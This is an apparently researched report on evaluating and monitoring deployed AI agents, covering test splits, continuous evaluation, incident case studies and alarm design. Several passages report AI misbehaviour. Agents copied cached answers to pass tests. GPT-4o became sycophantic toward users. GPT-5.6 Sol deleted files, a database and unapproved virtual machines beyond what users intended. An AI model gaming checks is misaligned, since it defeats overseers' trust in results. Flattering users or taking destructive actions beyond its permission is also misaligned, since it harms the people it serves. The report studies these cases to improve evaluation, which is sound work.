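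### Why the results differ

The studies used different models, optimisers and tasks, so comparing them cannot isolate a cause. The table lists the conditions that seem most relevant.

| Study | Tasks for choosing a version | Unseen test tasks | Score before editing | Average change on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 10 | 34 | 63.2% | 0.0 points |
| Zhou and colleagues, three benchmarks | At most 30 | 18–120 | 37–76% | +0.1 |
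| Ursekar and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 36 | 36 | 24.1% | About +10 |
| Zhao and colleagues, retail | 20 | 74 | 18.2% (all four trials) | +14.9 |

The evidence is strongest for the starting harness, because Ursekar and colleagues varied it while keeping the benchmark and the optimisers the same. On Terminal-Bench, the average gain was about 31 points from a harness that solved nothing, 10 points from one that solved 24% and one point from one that solved 38%. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced their carefully written starting skill with a three-word one. Two optimisers then gained 18 and 19 points on a set of business tasks, but finished only about where they had when starting from the good skill. Large gains often mean that an optimiser has caught up with ordinary good design.

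A low starting score does not guarantee that tuning will improve performance on unseen tasks. In *Measure Then Revise*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) started with an agent that solved about 38% of τ-bench retail tasks. Prompt edits and added checks before database changes shifted its success rate on unseen tasks by between −3.0 and +0.2 points. On the main split of 50 search tasks and 65 unseen ones, rules written to correct failures raised success by only two or three points on tasks the agent had previously failed and lowered it by 26 points on tasks it had previously solved.

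Code that decided how much reasoning the model should do at each step worked much better, and 172 of 180 such programs beat the original harness on unseen tasks. Most of that benefit came from extra computing. The best method gained 11.6 points while using 1.79 times as many output tokens, whereas setting the model to medium effort throughout gained 9.1 points with 1.64 times as many. The difference between the two gains was not statistically significant. A team that skips this comparison could spend weeks optimising a harness for a gain it could have had by changing one setting.

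Restricting the edits also seems to help. PRISM allows only three kinds of change to the code around tools: correcting a malformed argument, blocking a call with an error message, and blocking a call until the agent has met some precondition. When Zhao and colleagues removed this restriction, the average retail gain fell from 14.9 points to 4.7. This is consistent with the theory, since an optimiser with fewer possible edits has fewer ways to fit particular tasks, but unrestricted edits may also break the agent more often.

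The evidence on feedback is mixed. PRISM scored two points lower on retail and almost nine points lower on telecom when it consulted the gate set only once at the end instead of after every round, though the researchers scored the two telecom variants by slightly different procedures. Ding and colleagues gave one optimiser total scores from a validation set and concluded that this did not prevent overfitting. Set size does not explain the mixed results either, because PRISM achieved large gains with a gate set of only 20 retail tasks.

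### Rules for splitting, sealing and refreshing tasks

The shop should split its tasks by situation, so that all variants of one late return go in the same group. Paired tasks that differ in one fact should also stay together, since a developer who has read one already knows what the other tests. Each group should contain a similar mix of requests. Sah and colleagues found that 9% of the test tasks in τ-bench retail omit the order number and 40% contain a conditional request. None of the original training tasks do either, so an agent tuned on them never practises these situations.

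How to divide the tasks depends on how many there are. The figures below are rough guides based on the standard errors given earlier, except the lower limit of 20, which comes from Wahi.

- **Fewer than 20 tasks.** Do not split them. One task in a held-out group of four is worth 25 points, so the group could detect only a collapse. Use everything for development and do not present the score as a success rate.
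- **About 20 to 100 tasks.** Use two groups, with perhaps a third of the tasks sealed. A separate validation set of ten or fifteen would mostly reward luck. Treat the sealed group as an alarm for large losses.
- **More than about 150 tasks.** Use three groups. With 200 tasks, the shop could take 80 for development, 60 for validation and 60 for the final test. At an 80% success rate, the final score would still have a margin of about ten points either way.

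A team without enough tasks to split can instead ask Wahi's question about every new rule and reject edits that copy long phrases from a task. It can also require a winning version to win again in a second run. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, requiring a second win reduced the share of unchanged candidates that passed as improvements from 24–41% to 6–17%, while keeping 55–94% of edits that truly solved two more tasks.

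Developers can also use stored results to correct for lucky selection. They divide the tasks randomly into halves, pick the best version on one half and measure it on the other, then swap the halves. They repeat this with many random divisions. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) used this method to check whether an optimiser had overlooked better prompts. The best rejected prompts seemed to score 0.021 higher on the test data than the prompts the optimiser had returned, but the advantage vanished (−0.001) after the correction. The method cannot correct for edits that a developer wrote after reading the tasks in both halves.

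Sealing has to be enforced technically, because an instruction not to look is easy to break by accident. The sealed tasks, their reference solutions and all earlier results should be stored where neither the agent nor the optimiser can read them. In one of Wahi's early set-ups, agents found cached result files and copied the expected answers. They passed all 47 cases, compared with 68.1% in a clean environment. The copying came to light because one of the cases was faulty and no agent could pass it without copying. Wahi now includes such cases deliberately.

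Developers should decide in advance when to open the sealed set, for instance before each major release, and run both the original and final versions on it. Hu and Tang found that comparing the two versions on 64 unused items removed the bias in the reported gain on average, although single estimates were still off by about six points. Where possible, the comparison should also include a run of the original version with as much compute as the final version uses.

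Once the shop makes an edit because of a result from the sealed set, those tasks become development tasks and it needs new sealed tasks. The simplest source is later requests, which could not have influenced any earlier edit. In the VERSE experiments, Wang and colleagues took their training and validation tasks from releases up to February 2026 and their test tasks from the March and July releases. The shop could seal a sample of each quarter's new requests before any developer reads them, and move the previous quarter's sample to the development or regression set.

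## Why evaluate continuously instead of after failures?

A score on sealed tasks shows how well the agent performed on the day of the test. After that, the shop could wait for customers to complain before testing again, or it could evaluate continuously, which means running evals on the live system at regular intervals even when nobody has edited it.

One reason to evaluate continuously is that an agent can get worse even if its owner changes nothing. In spring 2026, for example, faulty changes by Anthropic affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, so companies that used it could get worse results with the same prompts and tools.

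Many such faults also produce no error message. On 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to several Claude models began failing at 17:23 UTC. According to the status report *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), Anthropic announced an investigation six minutes later. By contrast, a bug that made some of Claude's answers worse without causing visible errors lasted from 5 August to 4 September 2025.

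The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more harm it does. Suppose the shop pays 200 refunds a day, and a supplier's change makes the agent overpay 3% of them by $16 each. Customers who receive too much money have little reason to complain. The shop loses $96 a day, which comes to $192 if it notices after two days and about $4,000 if it notices after six weeks.

Three incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI support this argument but also complicate it, because both companies were already running evaluations.

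### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs, August to September 2025

In August 2025, three bugs in the servers and software that run Claude made some of its answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them.

| Bug | Start | Main fix | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 September | Worse answers to 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and to 16% in the worst hour |
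| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious syntax errors in code |
| Faulty selection of the next token | 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | The most probable token sometimes dropped out |

The first bug sent short requests to servers intended for very long ones. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic greatly increased the number of misdirected requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some had many, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there.

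A workaround hid the third bug for months. Anthropic added it in December 2024 after noticing that its servers occasionally dropped the most probable token. In August 2025, Anthropic fixed what it believed was the root cause and removed the workaround, which exposed the deeper bug. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools.

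Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August as the complaints became more frequent. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the increase with that day's traffic change.

Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a fault adds an error to 20% of trials and the agent repairs four out of five of these errors, the success rate falls by at most four percentage points. Anthropic also said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

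Anthropic promised evaluations that could better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also promised better tools for investigating users' reports without sacrificing their privacy.

### Three changes to Claude Code, March to April 2026

Users of Claude Code complained about its quality again in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes to the product around the models.

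On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal evals had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default, so the company reversed the change on 7 April. The evals had detected the loss of quality, but Anthropic had misjudged how much it would matter to users.

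From 26 March to 10 April, a bug made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic had wanted to make it cheaper to resume a session after a break of more than an hour. The harness was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, when the user returned, but the bug made it do so on every later turn as well, so Claude had less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. The bug got past code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only after a long break, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

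From 16 to 20 April, a new line in the system prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no regressions. While investigating complaints that had begun in early March, before the line was added, Anthropic ran a broader set of evals and removed lines from the prompt to measure their effects. One eval showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so Anthropic withdrew the line.

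The changes affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline. At first, neither internal use nor evals reproduced the problems. Some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's initial response, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*.

InfoQ also describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. Users' explanations were sometimes less reliable than their observations. In a Hacker News discussion, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied to one detailed analysis, saying that the suspected setting hid the model's reasoning from the screen but did not reduce it.

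Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use exactly the same version as the public. It also promised to run a broad set of evals on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to continue testing the effect of individual lines of the prompt. Changes that might make the model less capable would go through a trial period and then a gradual release.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update, April 2025

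The third incident involved GPT-4o, a chat model in ChatGPT and not an agent. It is still relevant because OpenAI used the same kinds of offline and online tests that agent developers use.

OpenAI began releasing an update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

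The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One was an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Offline evaluations generally looked good, as did an A/B test comparing the reactions of a small group of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the positive reactions from users. Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evals and A/B tests over its testers.

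The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI's A/B tests use measures such as thumbs-up ratings, and the update had also trained the model on those ratings. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval.

OpenAI also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. Sycophancy can do more harm in such conversations, so tests that were once adequate can become too narrow even if the model stays the same.

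OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates.

### Would more frequent evaluation have helped?

The routing bug of August 2025 is the best argument for continuous evaluation. It grew because of a routine change in traffic, so even a perfect test of the model before release would have missed it. Regular tests on the production servers could have encountered it.

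Even with those tests, the bug would have been hard to detect at first, because it affected only 0.8% of requests. If it had ruined the same share of conversations, the overall success rate would have fallen by only 0.8 percentage points, and an ordinary comparison would need almost 20,000 tasks to detect that reliably. Testing each type of server separately makes such a bug much easier to detect, because its full effect appears in the faulty type's results. OpenAI later did this for its coding agent, Codex, and found slightly worse results on some older hardware, which it removed.

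Running the tests more often would not have caught the other faults unless the tests also changed. The original suite had shown no regressions from the shorter-messages prompt in several weeks of testing, so running it every hour would probably have shown none either. OpenAI's evaluations did not include a release test for sycophancy.

Most eval trials run without interruption and would never trigger the lost-reasoning bug, so catching it required a test with a long break. The shop should include a task in which a customer leaves to look for a receipt and returns 70 minutes later. The agent should still know which order the customer wants to return and what it has already checked. The test also has to run on the harness that customers use, since Anthropic's staff often tested a different version of Claude Code from the one customers used.

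Frequent tests can still miss a drop in performance if they are small. Marginlab, a public tracker, runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change has to reach about 13.8 points to be statistically significant in one day's results. The threshold falls to 4.8 points after a week (350 results) and 2.3 points after four weeks (1,400 results). A three-point drop would therefore usually not be significant even in a week's results, and the harmful prompt line was live for only four days.

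The tracker's maker acknowledged on Hacker News that the daily results were "not super useful" and estimated that running 50 tasks a day would cost $100 to $150 at API prices. A co-author of SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, which would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day at the same price per task.

### What user reports find and what they cost

User reports prompted the investigations in both Anthropic incidents and helped OpenAI recognise the sycophancy. These reports cover real use, including situations that no developer thought to test. The sycophancy was conspicuous and affected many people, and it took OpenAI only about two days after the full release to recognise it.

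Investigating reports can take a lot of engineers' time, however. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI responded to complaints about Codex in autumn 2025. OpenAI was already running evals continuously, and neither its own use of Codex nor its main product statistics showed an obvious problem. It still assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full-time. They handled more than 100 reports a day, removed over 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off) and re-reviewed more than 100 code changes.

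The engineers found several smaller causes rather than one large one. Besides the older hardware, the agent performed worse after repeatedly summarising long conversations to free up space. Another bug, which affected less than 0.25% of sessions, sometimes made the model switch languages mid-sentence. During the investigation, OpenAI improved its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware it had used.

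Even this search missed a fault in a version of Codex released on 1 October 2025. Some commands that the agent ran received different environment variables (system settings) from those in the user's own session. The fault produced no obvious error message and appeared only in public releases on certain computers. According to Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the report that identified its cause came on 8 January 2026, more than three months after the release.

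Reports are also less useful when nobody is watching the agent. A developer quoted by InfoQ pointed out that people can correct a drop in quality during a conversation, but in an automated process they may notice it only several tasks later. A small business receives few reports. If a fault affects six of the shop's customers a day and one in 20 complains, the shop will get about one complaint every three days and could easily mistake the complaints for unrelated incidents.

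### When the first failure is already too late

In July 2026, users reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files and data. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes three cases. One developer recovered his files from backups, another said the model had cleared a live database, and an investor lost almost all the files on his Mac.

OpenAI had seen related behaviour before release. It reported in its system card that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks, although this remained uncommon. In one internal case, according to Ticong, a user approved deleting three named virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it chose three others without asking and deleted work on them.

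After investigating a handful of reports, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the deletions most often occurred when Codex had full access to the computer without protective restrictions. In his statement, quoted by Willison, he said the model tried to redefine the user's home directory as a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* reported that OpenAI was preparing security updates.

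More frequent evaluation would not have solved this problem, because OpenAI already knew about the general tendency. Fast user reports could protect later users, but they could not restore the first user's files. When an agent can take irreversible actions, its developers also need to limit those actions in advance. For the shop, one such limit caps "issue refund" at the price the customer paid.

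### Is continuous evaluation worth the cost?

Anthropic and OpenAI can test their own changes before releasing them. The shop often does not know when its suppliers have changed something, so it has more reason to run tests on a schedule. How often it should run them depends on their cost and the harm they might prevent.

Suppose each test conversation costs $0.12 and the shop needs about 1,400 of them to detect a three-point drop. One run costs $168, so weekly runs cost about $8,700 a year. If a fault costs $96 a day, finding it after half a week instead of six weeks saves about $3,700. The weekly runs would save money if they caught at least three such faults a year. This calculation leaves out lost customers and staff time spent investigating false alarms.

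The shop can reduce the cost by running a small regression set every day and the full suite when a supplier announces a change or complaints increase. It can also compare every live refund with the price the customer paid, which would reveal overpayments on the first day at almost no cost. The larger scheduled suite is most useful for faults this check cannot find, such as an agent starting to explain the return policy incorrectly.

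## How is a deployed agent monitored, and how do its failures become tests?

Checking every refund against the purchase price finds overpayments, but it can't find wrong explanations or new kinds of request that the agent handles badly, so teams combine several methods. The table applies Anthropic's comparison of these methods to the shop's agent and adds rough speeds.

| Method | What it finds | How fast | What it misses |
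|---|---|---|---|
| Recording transcripts | Tool errors, slow or expensive steps | Minutes | Wrong answers that cause no error |
| Fixed eval set, run on a schedule | Changes in the model, tools or harness | Hours for a large drop, weeks for a small one | Requests unlike its tasks |
| Grading real sessions | Wrong answers in actual use | A day to several weeks | Rare failures, and anything the grader does not check |
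| User feedback | Problems nobody anticipated | Hours to weeks | Errors that customers don't notice or that benefit them |
| Gradual rollout and A/B tests | Effects of the team's own changes on customers | Days to weeks | Suppliers' changes, which affect both versions |

### Recording transcripts

The other methods depend on good records. Each transcript should include the messages and tool calls, the time and cost of every step, and the versions of the model, prompt and tools.

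In *From traces to experiments*, Virani, Goetz-Weiss and Silva recommend studying transcripts in groups as well as one at a time. They work at Datadog, which sells monitoring software. In their example, a support agent's summaries are 89% complete for short conversations but 68% complete for those with more than 15 messages. Customers also reopen 12% of the long cases, twice the overall rate. An average across all conversations would partly hide this weakness. The example also shows why a team should link each transcript to what happened afterwards, such as whether the customer reopened the case.

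A transcript may not contain enough information to rerun the session. When Datadog tried to rerun live investigations by Bits, its agent for diagnosing technical faults, the environments had changed and some of the data the agent had consulted had expired. Datadog had to build an offline system that could replay realistic scenarios. The shop can avoid much of this trouble by saving the order record, the policy then in force and the date with each transcript.

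### Running a fixed eval set on the live build

A scheduled run gives the same tasks to the agent customers are using. In Anthropic's release-gate example, this happens every night at 2 a.m. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* advises teams to prove that users in every region reach the exact release that passed the tests.

A fixed set of tasks can distinguish a change in the agent from a change in what customers request. Suppose the agent handles 93% of ordinary requests correctly but only 63% of requests to return a gift. If gift returns make up 10% of requests, its overall success rate is 90%. In January their share rises to 20%, and the rate falls to 87%, although the agent is no worse at either kind of request. The score on the fixed set does not fall, because its mix of tasks has not changed.

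| Fixed set | Live sessions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The model, a tool or the harness changed |
| Steady | Falls | Requests changed, or a fault affects situations missing from the fixed set |
| Falls | Steady | The test environment broke, a task is out of date, or the fault affects requests that are rare in live use |

In the second case, the shop should compare success rates for each kind of request. If both rates are unchanged, the new mix explains the drop. If the rate for gift returns has also fallen, the developers need to read the gift-return transcripts. The fixed set must also be large enough to reveal a drop of this size, because otherwise a steady score is weak evidence that performance hasn't fallen.

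Microsoft warns that editing a judge's prompt or threshold can change scores even when the agent behaves as before. The shop can check for this by having the judge regrade the same 50 stored transcripts with every run.

A fixed test set can also be unrealistic from the start. 8th Light's *Production is the New Prototype* describes an agent for the ride company Lyft that performed poorly after release. The simulated users in its tests had been polite and patient and had given detailed answers, while real riders were impatient and answered in one or two words. The developers trained a model on riders' actual messages and used it to play characters such as the "Refund Seeker". This made the tests harder and brought their results closer to live performance.

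### Grading a sample of real sessions

A live session has no reference solution, so graders mostly check whether its parts agree with one another. Microsoft's Foundry agent platform checks whether the supplied information supports the agent's reply, whether the agent followed its instructions, and whether it chose suitable tools and arguments. Other checks look for tool errors and for repeated calls that change data, such as a second refund for the same order.

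Rare failures cause a problem even for a good judge. Suppose a judge looks for one type of failure that occurs in 0.5% of sessions. It flags 90% of the sessions with the failure (its recall) and wrongly flags 2% of the others. In 10,000 sessions:

- 50 contain the failure, and the judge flags 45 of them.
- 9,950 do not, and the judge flags 199 of them.
- The judge is therefore right in 45 of its 244 flags, or about 18%.

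If the shop grades 200 sessions a day, it gets about five flags, of which about one is correct. A specialist can check five transcripts in under an hour. The number of flags is a poor way to detect a rise in failures, because if the failure became twice as common, flags would rise only from 4.9 to 5.8 a day.

A second check can remove many false flags. Suppose it confirms 80% of the real failures and 10% of the false flags, and its errors are independent of the first judge's. Then 64% of the remaining flags are correct, but the two checks together find only 36 of the 50 failures.

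Agent Gym, the framework by Omran and colleagues, runs the same check up to three times and reports a violation only if all three runs find one. If the runs' errors were independent, this would almost eliminate false alarms but reduce recall from 90% to 73%. In practice, a model may misread the same sentence all three times, so a different kind of check, such as code, is likely to help more.

People should read some unflagged sessions too. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes teams whose judges send low-confidence cases to experts, who also review a random sample of the high-confidence ones. If the shop's specialist reads five random sessions a day, an unforeseen type of failure will turn up about once a week if it affects 3% of sessions, but only about once every 200 days if it affects 0.1%.

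### Setting an alarm

If the agent normally succeeds in 90% of sessions and the shop grades 200 sessions a day, the standard error of one day's score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. A three-point fall in one day is 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone produces a score that low about once every 13 days. Over a week, with 1,400 sessions, the standard error shrinks to 0.8 points, so the same fall is 3.7 standard errors, which chance would almost never produce.

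The simplest alarm is a control chart, a method from factory quality control. The shop plots each day's score and investigates when it falls below a fixed limit. This works well for sudden, large drops but is slow to detect small ones because it checks each day's score separately.

A cumulative-sum alarm, or CUSUM, adds up small shortfalls. To detect a three-point fall, the shop would do the following each day:

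1. Subtract the day's score from the normal 90%.
2. Subtract an allowance of 1.5 points, half the fall it wants to detect.
3. Add the result to a running total, and reset the total to zero if it becomes negative.
4. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a limit.

For example, daily scores of 87%, 88%, 85.5%, 86% and 86.5% bring the running total to 1.5, 2, 5, 7.5 and 9.5. With a limit of 8.5, the alarm sounds on the fifth day, although no single score would have triggered it.

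A lower limit shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. The approximate averages below assume that the normal rate is known and that days are independent.

| Alarm rule | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a three-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| One day's score below 85.8% | 44 | 4 |
| One day's score below 83.6% | 740 | 18 |
| Running total above 4.2 points | 80 | 3.5 |
| Running total above 6.4 points | 350 | 5 |
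| Running total above 8.5 points | 1,500 | 6 |

The CUSUM with a limit of 8.5 detects this fall three times as fast as the stricter control chart, with fewer false alarms. Real traffic will be less regular, since Monday's customers may differ from Saturday's.

False alarms also increase with the number of charts. If the shop tracks 20 kinds of request separately, each with a limit of 6.4, it can expect a false alarm about every two and a half weeks. It will also detect small changes more slowly, because each chart covers fewer sessions. A sensible compromise is to set separate alarms only for the most harmful failures and review the other groups weekly.

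### User feedback

Ratings and complaints come from the agent's users, but Anthropic notes that they are sparse, self-selected and biased towards severe problems, and that users rarely explain what went wrong.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 customers are satisfied, and 2% of the satisfied customers and 10% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating. The shop receives 18 positive and 10 negative ratings, so about 36% of ratings are negative although only 10% of customers were dissatisfied. If the shop then makes the rating button more prominent and 5% of satisfied customers respond, while the rate among dissatisfied customers stays the same, the negative share falls to about 18% even though the agent hasn't improved.

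Customer ratings also don't always reflect whether the agent acted correctly. A customer may leave a good rating after receiving too much money, or a bad one after the agent rightly refuses a request. The shop should therefore use feedback to choose transcripts to read, but estimate the failure rate from a random sample.

### Gradual rollout and A/B tests

In a gradual rollout, a team gives a new version to a small share of customers and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. If the shop starts with 5% of its 200 daily refunds, a fault that overpays 3% of refunds by $16 costs about $5 a day instead of $96. The fault is also harder to notice in a small group, because there is only a 26% chance that it affects any of the first day's ten refunds.

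An A/B test assigns customers randomly to the old or new version and compares the results. Both versions receive the same mix of requests, so a rush of gift returns cannot explain a difference between them. Virani and colleagues advise teams to keep each customer on one version throughout. They also recommend deciding in advance on the main measure of success, when the test will stop, and the "guardrails", measures such as cost and error rate that must not get worse.

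The test needs about 1,770 sessions per version to detect a fall from 90% to 87% with 80% power. A shop of this size takes 18 days to collect them if it splits its traffic equally. If the new version is worse, half the customers get it for all that time. Offline tests should therefore come first, to eliminate bad versions before they reach any customers.

### From a failed refund to a regression task

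*Learning agent skills from production traces* (Komma, Kim and colleagues) describes a real mistake by a retail support agent. A customer wanted to cancel a $33 order placed four hours earlier. The agent said that cancellation was free and promised a $33 refund, but its system prompt included a $5 fee for cancellations after two hours, so the refund should have been $28. The response time was normal and nothing appeared in the error log. Other transcripts from the same week showed the same mistake.

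Suppose this happened at the shop (the rest of the example is invented). A judge compares the agent's statements with the policy and flags the session. Since many flags are false, a refund specialist reads the transcript and confirms the error.

The developers first check that no tool was failing and that the grader had not changed. They then search for similar cancellations and find that the agent left out the fee in 12 of 40. They run a decision test 20 times, starting from the customer's request, and the model leaves out the fee seven times. The "check policy" tool returns only the text of the rules, so the model has to work out the time since the order and the amount.

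This test also provides a baseline. Here the unchanged agent replies correctly 65% of the time, so one successful rerun after an edit would be weak evidence that the edit fixed the failure. Microsoft's *Turn Agent Insights into Improvements* points out that a past failure may not happen again on replay, because outputs vary, data change and a simulated customer may behave differently.

The developers now write the regression task. It contains a fictional customer, a $33 order and a clock fixed at four hours after the purchase. A trial passes if the agent mentions the fee before the customer agrees and the records show exactly one refund, for $28. In a paired task, the customer cancels after one hour and should get the full $33, so an agent that always charges the fee will fail.

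They also turn the other 11 failures into tasks, using some to guide the repair and keeping the rest to test it. Microsoft's tool splits failures similarly and keeps each source conversation in only one group. When there is too little material to split, it uses the same failures for both purposes and reports this limitation.

The developers fix the failure by changing "check policy" so that it calculates the refund. Adding a sentence to the prompt would be quicker but would leave the calculation to the model. The new version passes all 20 trials of each task, but its failure rate on either task could still be as high as about 15%, according to the bound for error-free tests. The developers therefore also run the reserved tasks and the regression set, release the version to 5% of customers, and keep counting cancellations with a missing fee.

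All these reruns need a test copy of the payment system. Microsoft warns that its evaluations run the agent's real tools, so they can change connected systems even if the team never releases the new version.

Anthropic recommends that the team responsible for an incident write an eval for it and keep that eval permanently as a regression test. It also suggests measuring how long this takes and comparing how many regressions the tests catch before release with how many appear in live use.

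### Private data and unrepresentative suites

In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data, so storing transcripts indefinitely can create a serious privacy risk. Foundry redacts private content by default when it turns transcripts into a dataset, and Virani and colleagues advise teams to redact sensitive fields before they keep or reuse conversations.

But redaction can make a task useless. If the shop deletes every name and zip code, it can no longer test whether the agent checks a customer's identity. It should instead replace them with fictional ones that match across the conversation and the test database. Once the task works, the shop may be able to delete the original transcript.

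A suite made only of past failures is not a random sample of requests, and it omits any failures that monitoring missed. It also has no tests for ordinary functions that have never failed, so developers may break one without the suite detecting it.

Virani and colleagues recommend two separately scored sets, one that mirrors normal traffic and one with added difficult cases. To build the first, the shop needs a random sample of sessions, including successful ones. Foundry's sampling method filters out repetitive messages and selects diverse conversations. This helps find different problems, but it makes common requests look rarer than they are, so the sample doesn't represent normal traffic unless it is reweighted.

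### Current tools

Several companies sell software that automates parts of this process. Their own statements are the main evidence that it works.

In November 2026, Microsoft connected Foundry's live transcripts, expert comments and evaluations to an optimiser that proposes changes to an agent. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) reports that the feature that finds recurring problems is generally available, while the optimiser is still in preview. Foundry can also evaluate agents hosted elsewhere if they send transcripts in OpenTelemetry, a common format, according to Microsoft's *Register an agent that runs outside Foundry, find production issues with Insights*.

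For cases like the missing cancellation fee, Foundry can write a skill. One model draws lessons from transcripts and must quote evidence for each lesson. The system discards any quotation it can't find in the transcript, then drafts the skill. If the team has set up an evaluation, the system tests the skill on transcripts it did not learn from. A developer decides whether to use the skill. Komma and colleagues report an average gain of 9.2 points on Microsoft's internal benchmarks. When the system also had to write its own grading criteria, the criteria "pointed in the right direction" in 31 of 35 runs, so a team that relied on them would sometimes have been misled.

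InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) reports that Datadog added online experiments in the same month, which let teams compare versions of an agent on live traffic. Another Datadog tool drafts test cases and graders from live grades and users' ratings, and the team chooses which to keep. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* is a worked example rather than a finished service. It turns feedback on five runs of a financial agent into tests that developers can repeat.

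Agent Gym instead leaves the agent unchanged and corrects its output with rules. An expert describes an error in ordinary language, and a model turns the description into a rule. Code then checks that the rule applies to the faulty case and looks for unintended matches in a sample of other cases. If it finds any, the model narrows the rule, up to three times. The expert then decides whether to approve it. At the shop, such a rule could subtract the missing $5 before the payment goes out, but it would prevent a false promise only if it ran before the agent replied.

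A sample can miss cases where a rule would cause errors, so this procedure does not guarantee correct rules, although Omran and colleagues say it does. They have built the system only for processing invoices and have not published how much it improves accuracy. They recommend that developers eventually move frequently used corrections into the agent itself, since a growing list of rules becomes hard to manage.

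### How common are these practices?

Recording what agents do is more common than grading it. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports a public survey that received 1,340 responses between 18 November and 2 December 2025. The second column covers the respondents who already had agents in live use, about 57% of the total.

| Practice | All respondents | With agents in live use |
|---|---|---|
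| Some form of monitoring | 89% | 94% |
| Detailed records of individual steps | 62% | 71.5% |
| Online evaluation | 37.3% | 44.8% |
| No evaluation | 29.5% | 22.8% |

Just over half of all respondents (52.4%) ran offline evaluations on test sets. These figures probably overstate how common the practices are among companies in general, because LangChain sells monitoring and evaluation tools and its survey likely reached people interested in them. Sixty-three percent of respondents worked in technology, and about half worked at organisations with fewer than 100 people.

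Pan and colleagues collected more detailed evidence from fewer teams. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams with agents in live or pilot use and received 306 survey responses, 86 of them about deployed systems. Of the 20 teams, 15 had no curated set of tasks with expected results and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and live monitoring instead. The other five built their own sets, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

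In the survey, 74% said people checked their agents' outputs, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used rule-based checks. Only 31 respondents answered this question, so each percentage has a margin of error of more than 15 points. The researchers also recruited many participants through their own professional networks, and caution against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

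A more recent survey suggests that many companies find faults only after release. In August 2026, 140 readers and panel members answered questions from the news site VentureBeat (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). Among those whose organisations tested before release, 61% said that an agent or other language-model feature had passed internal tests and then caused a failure for customers within the past year.

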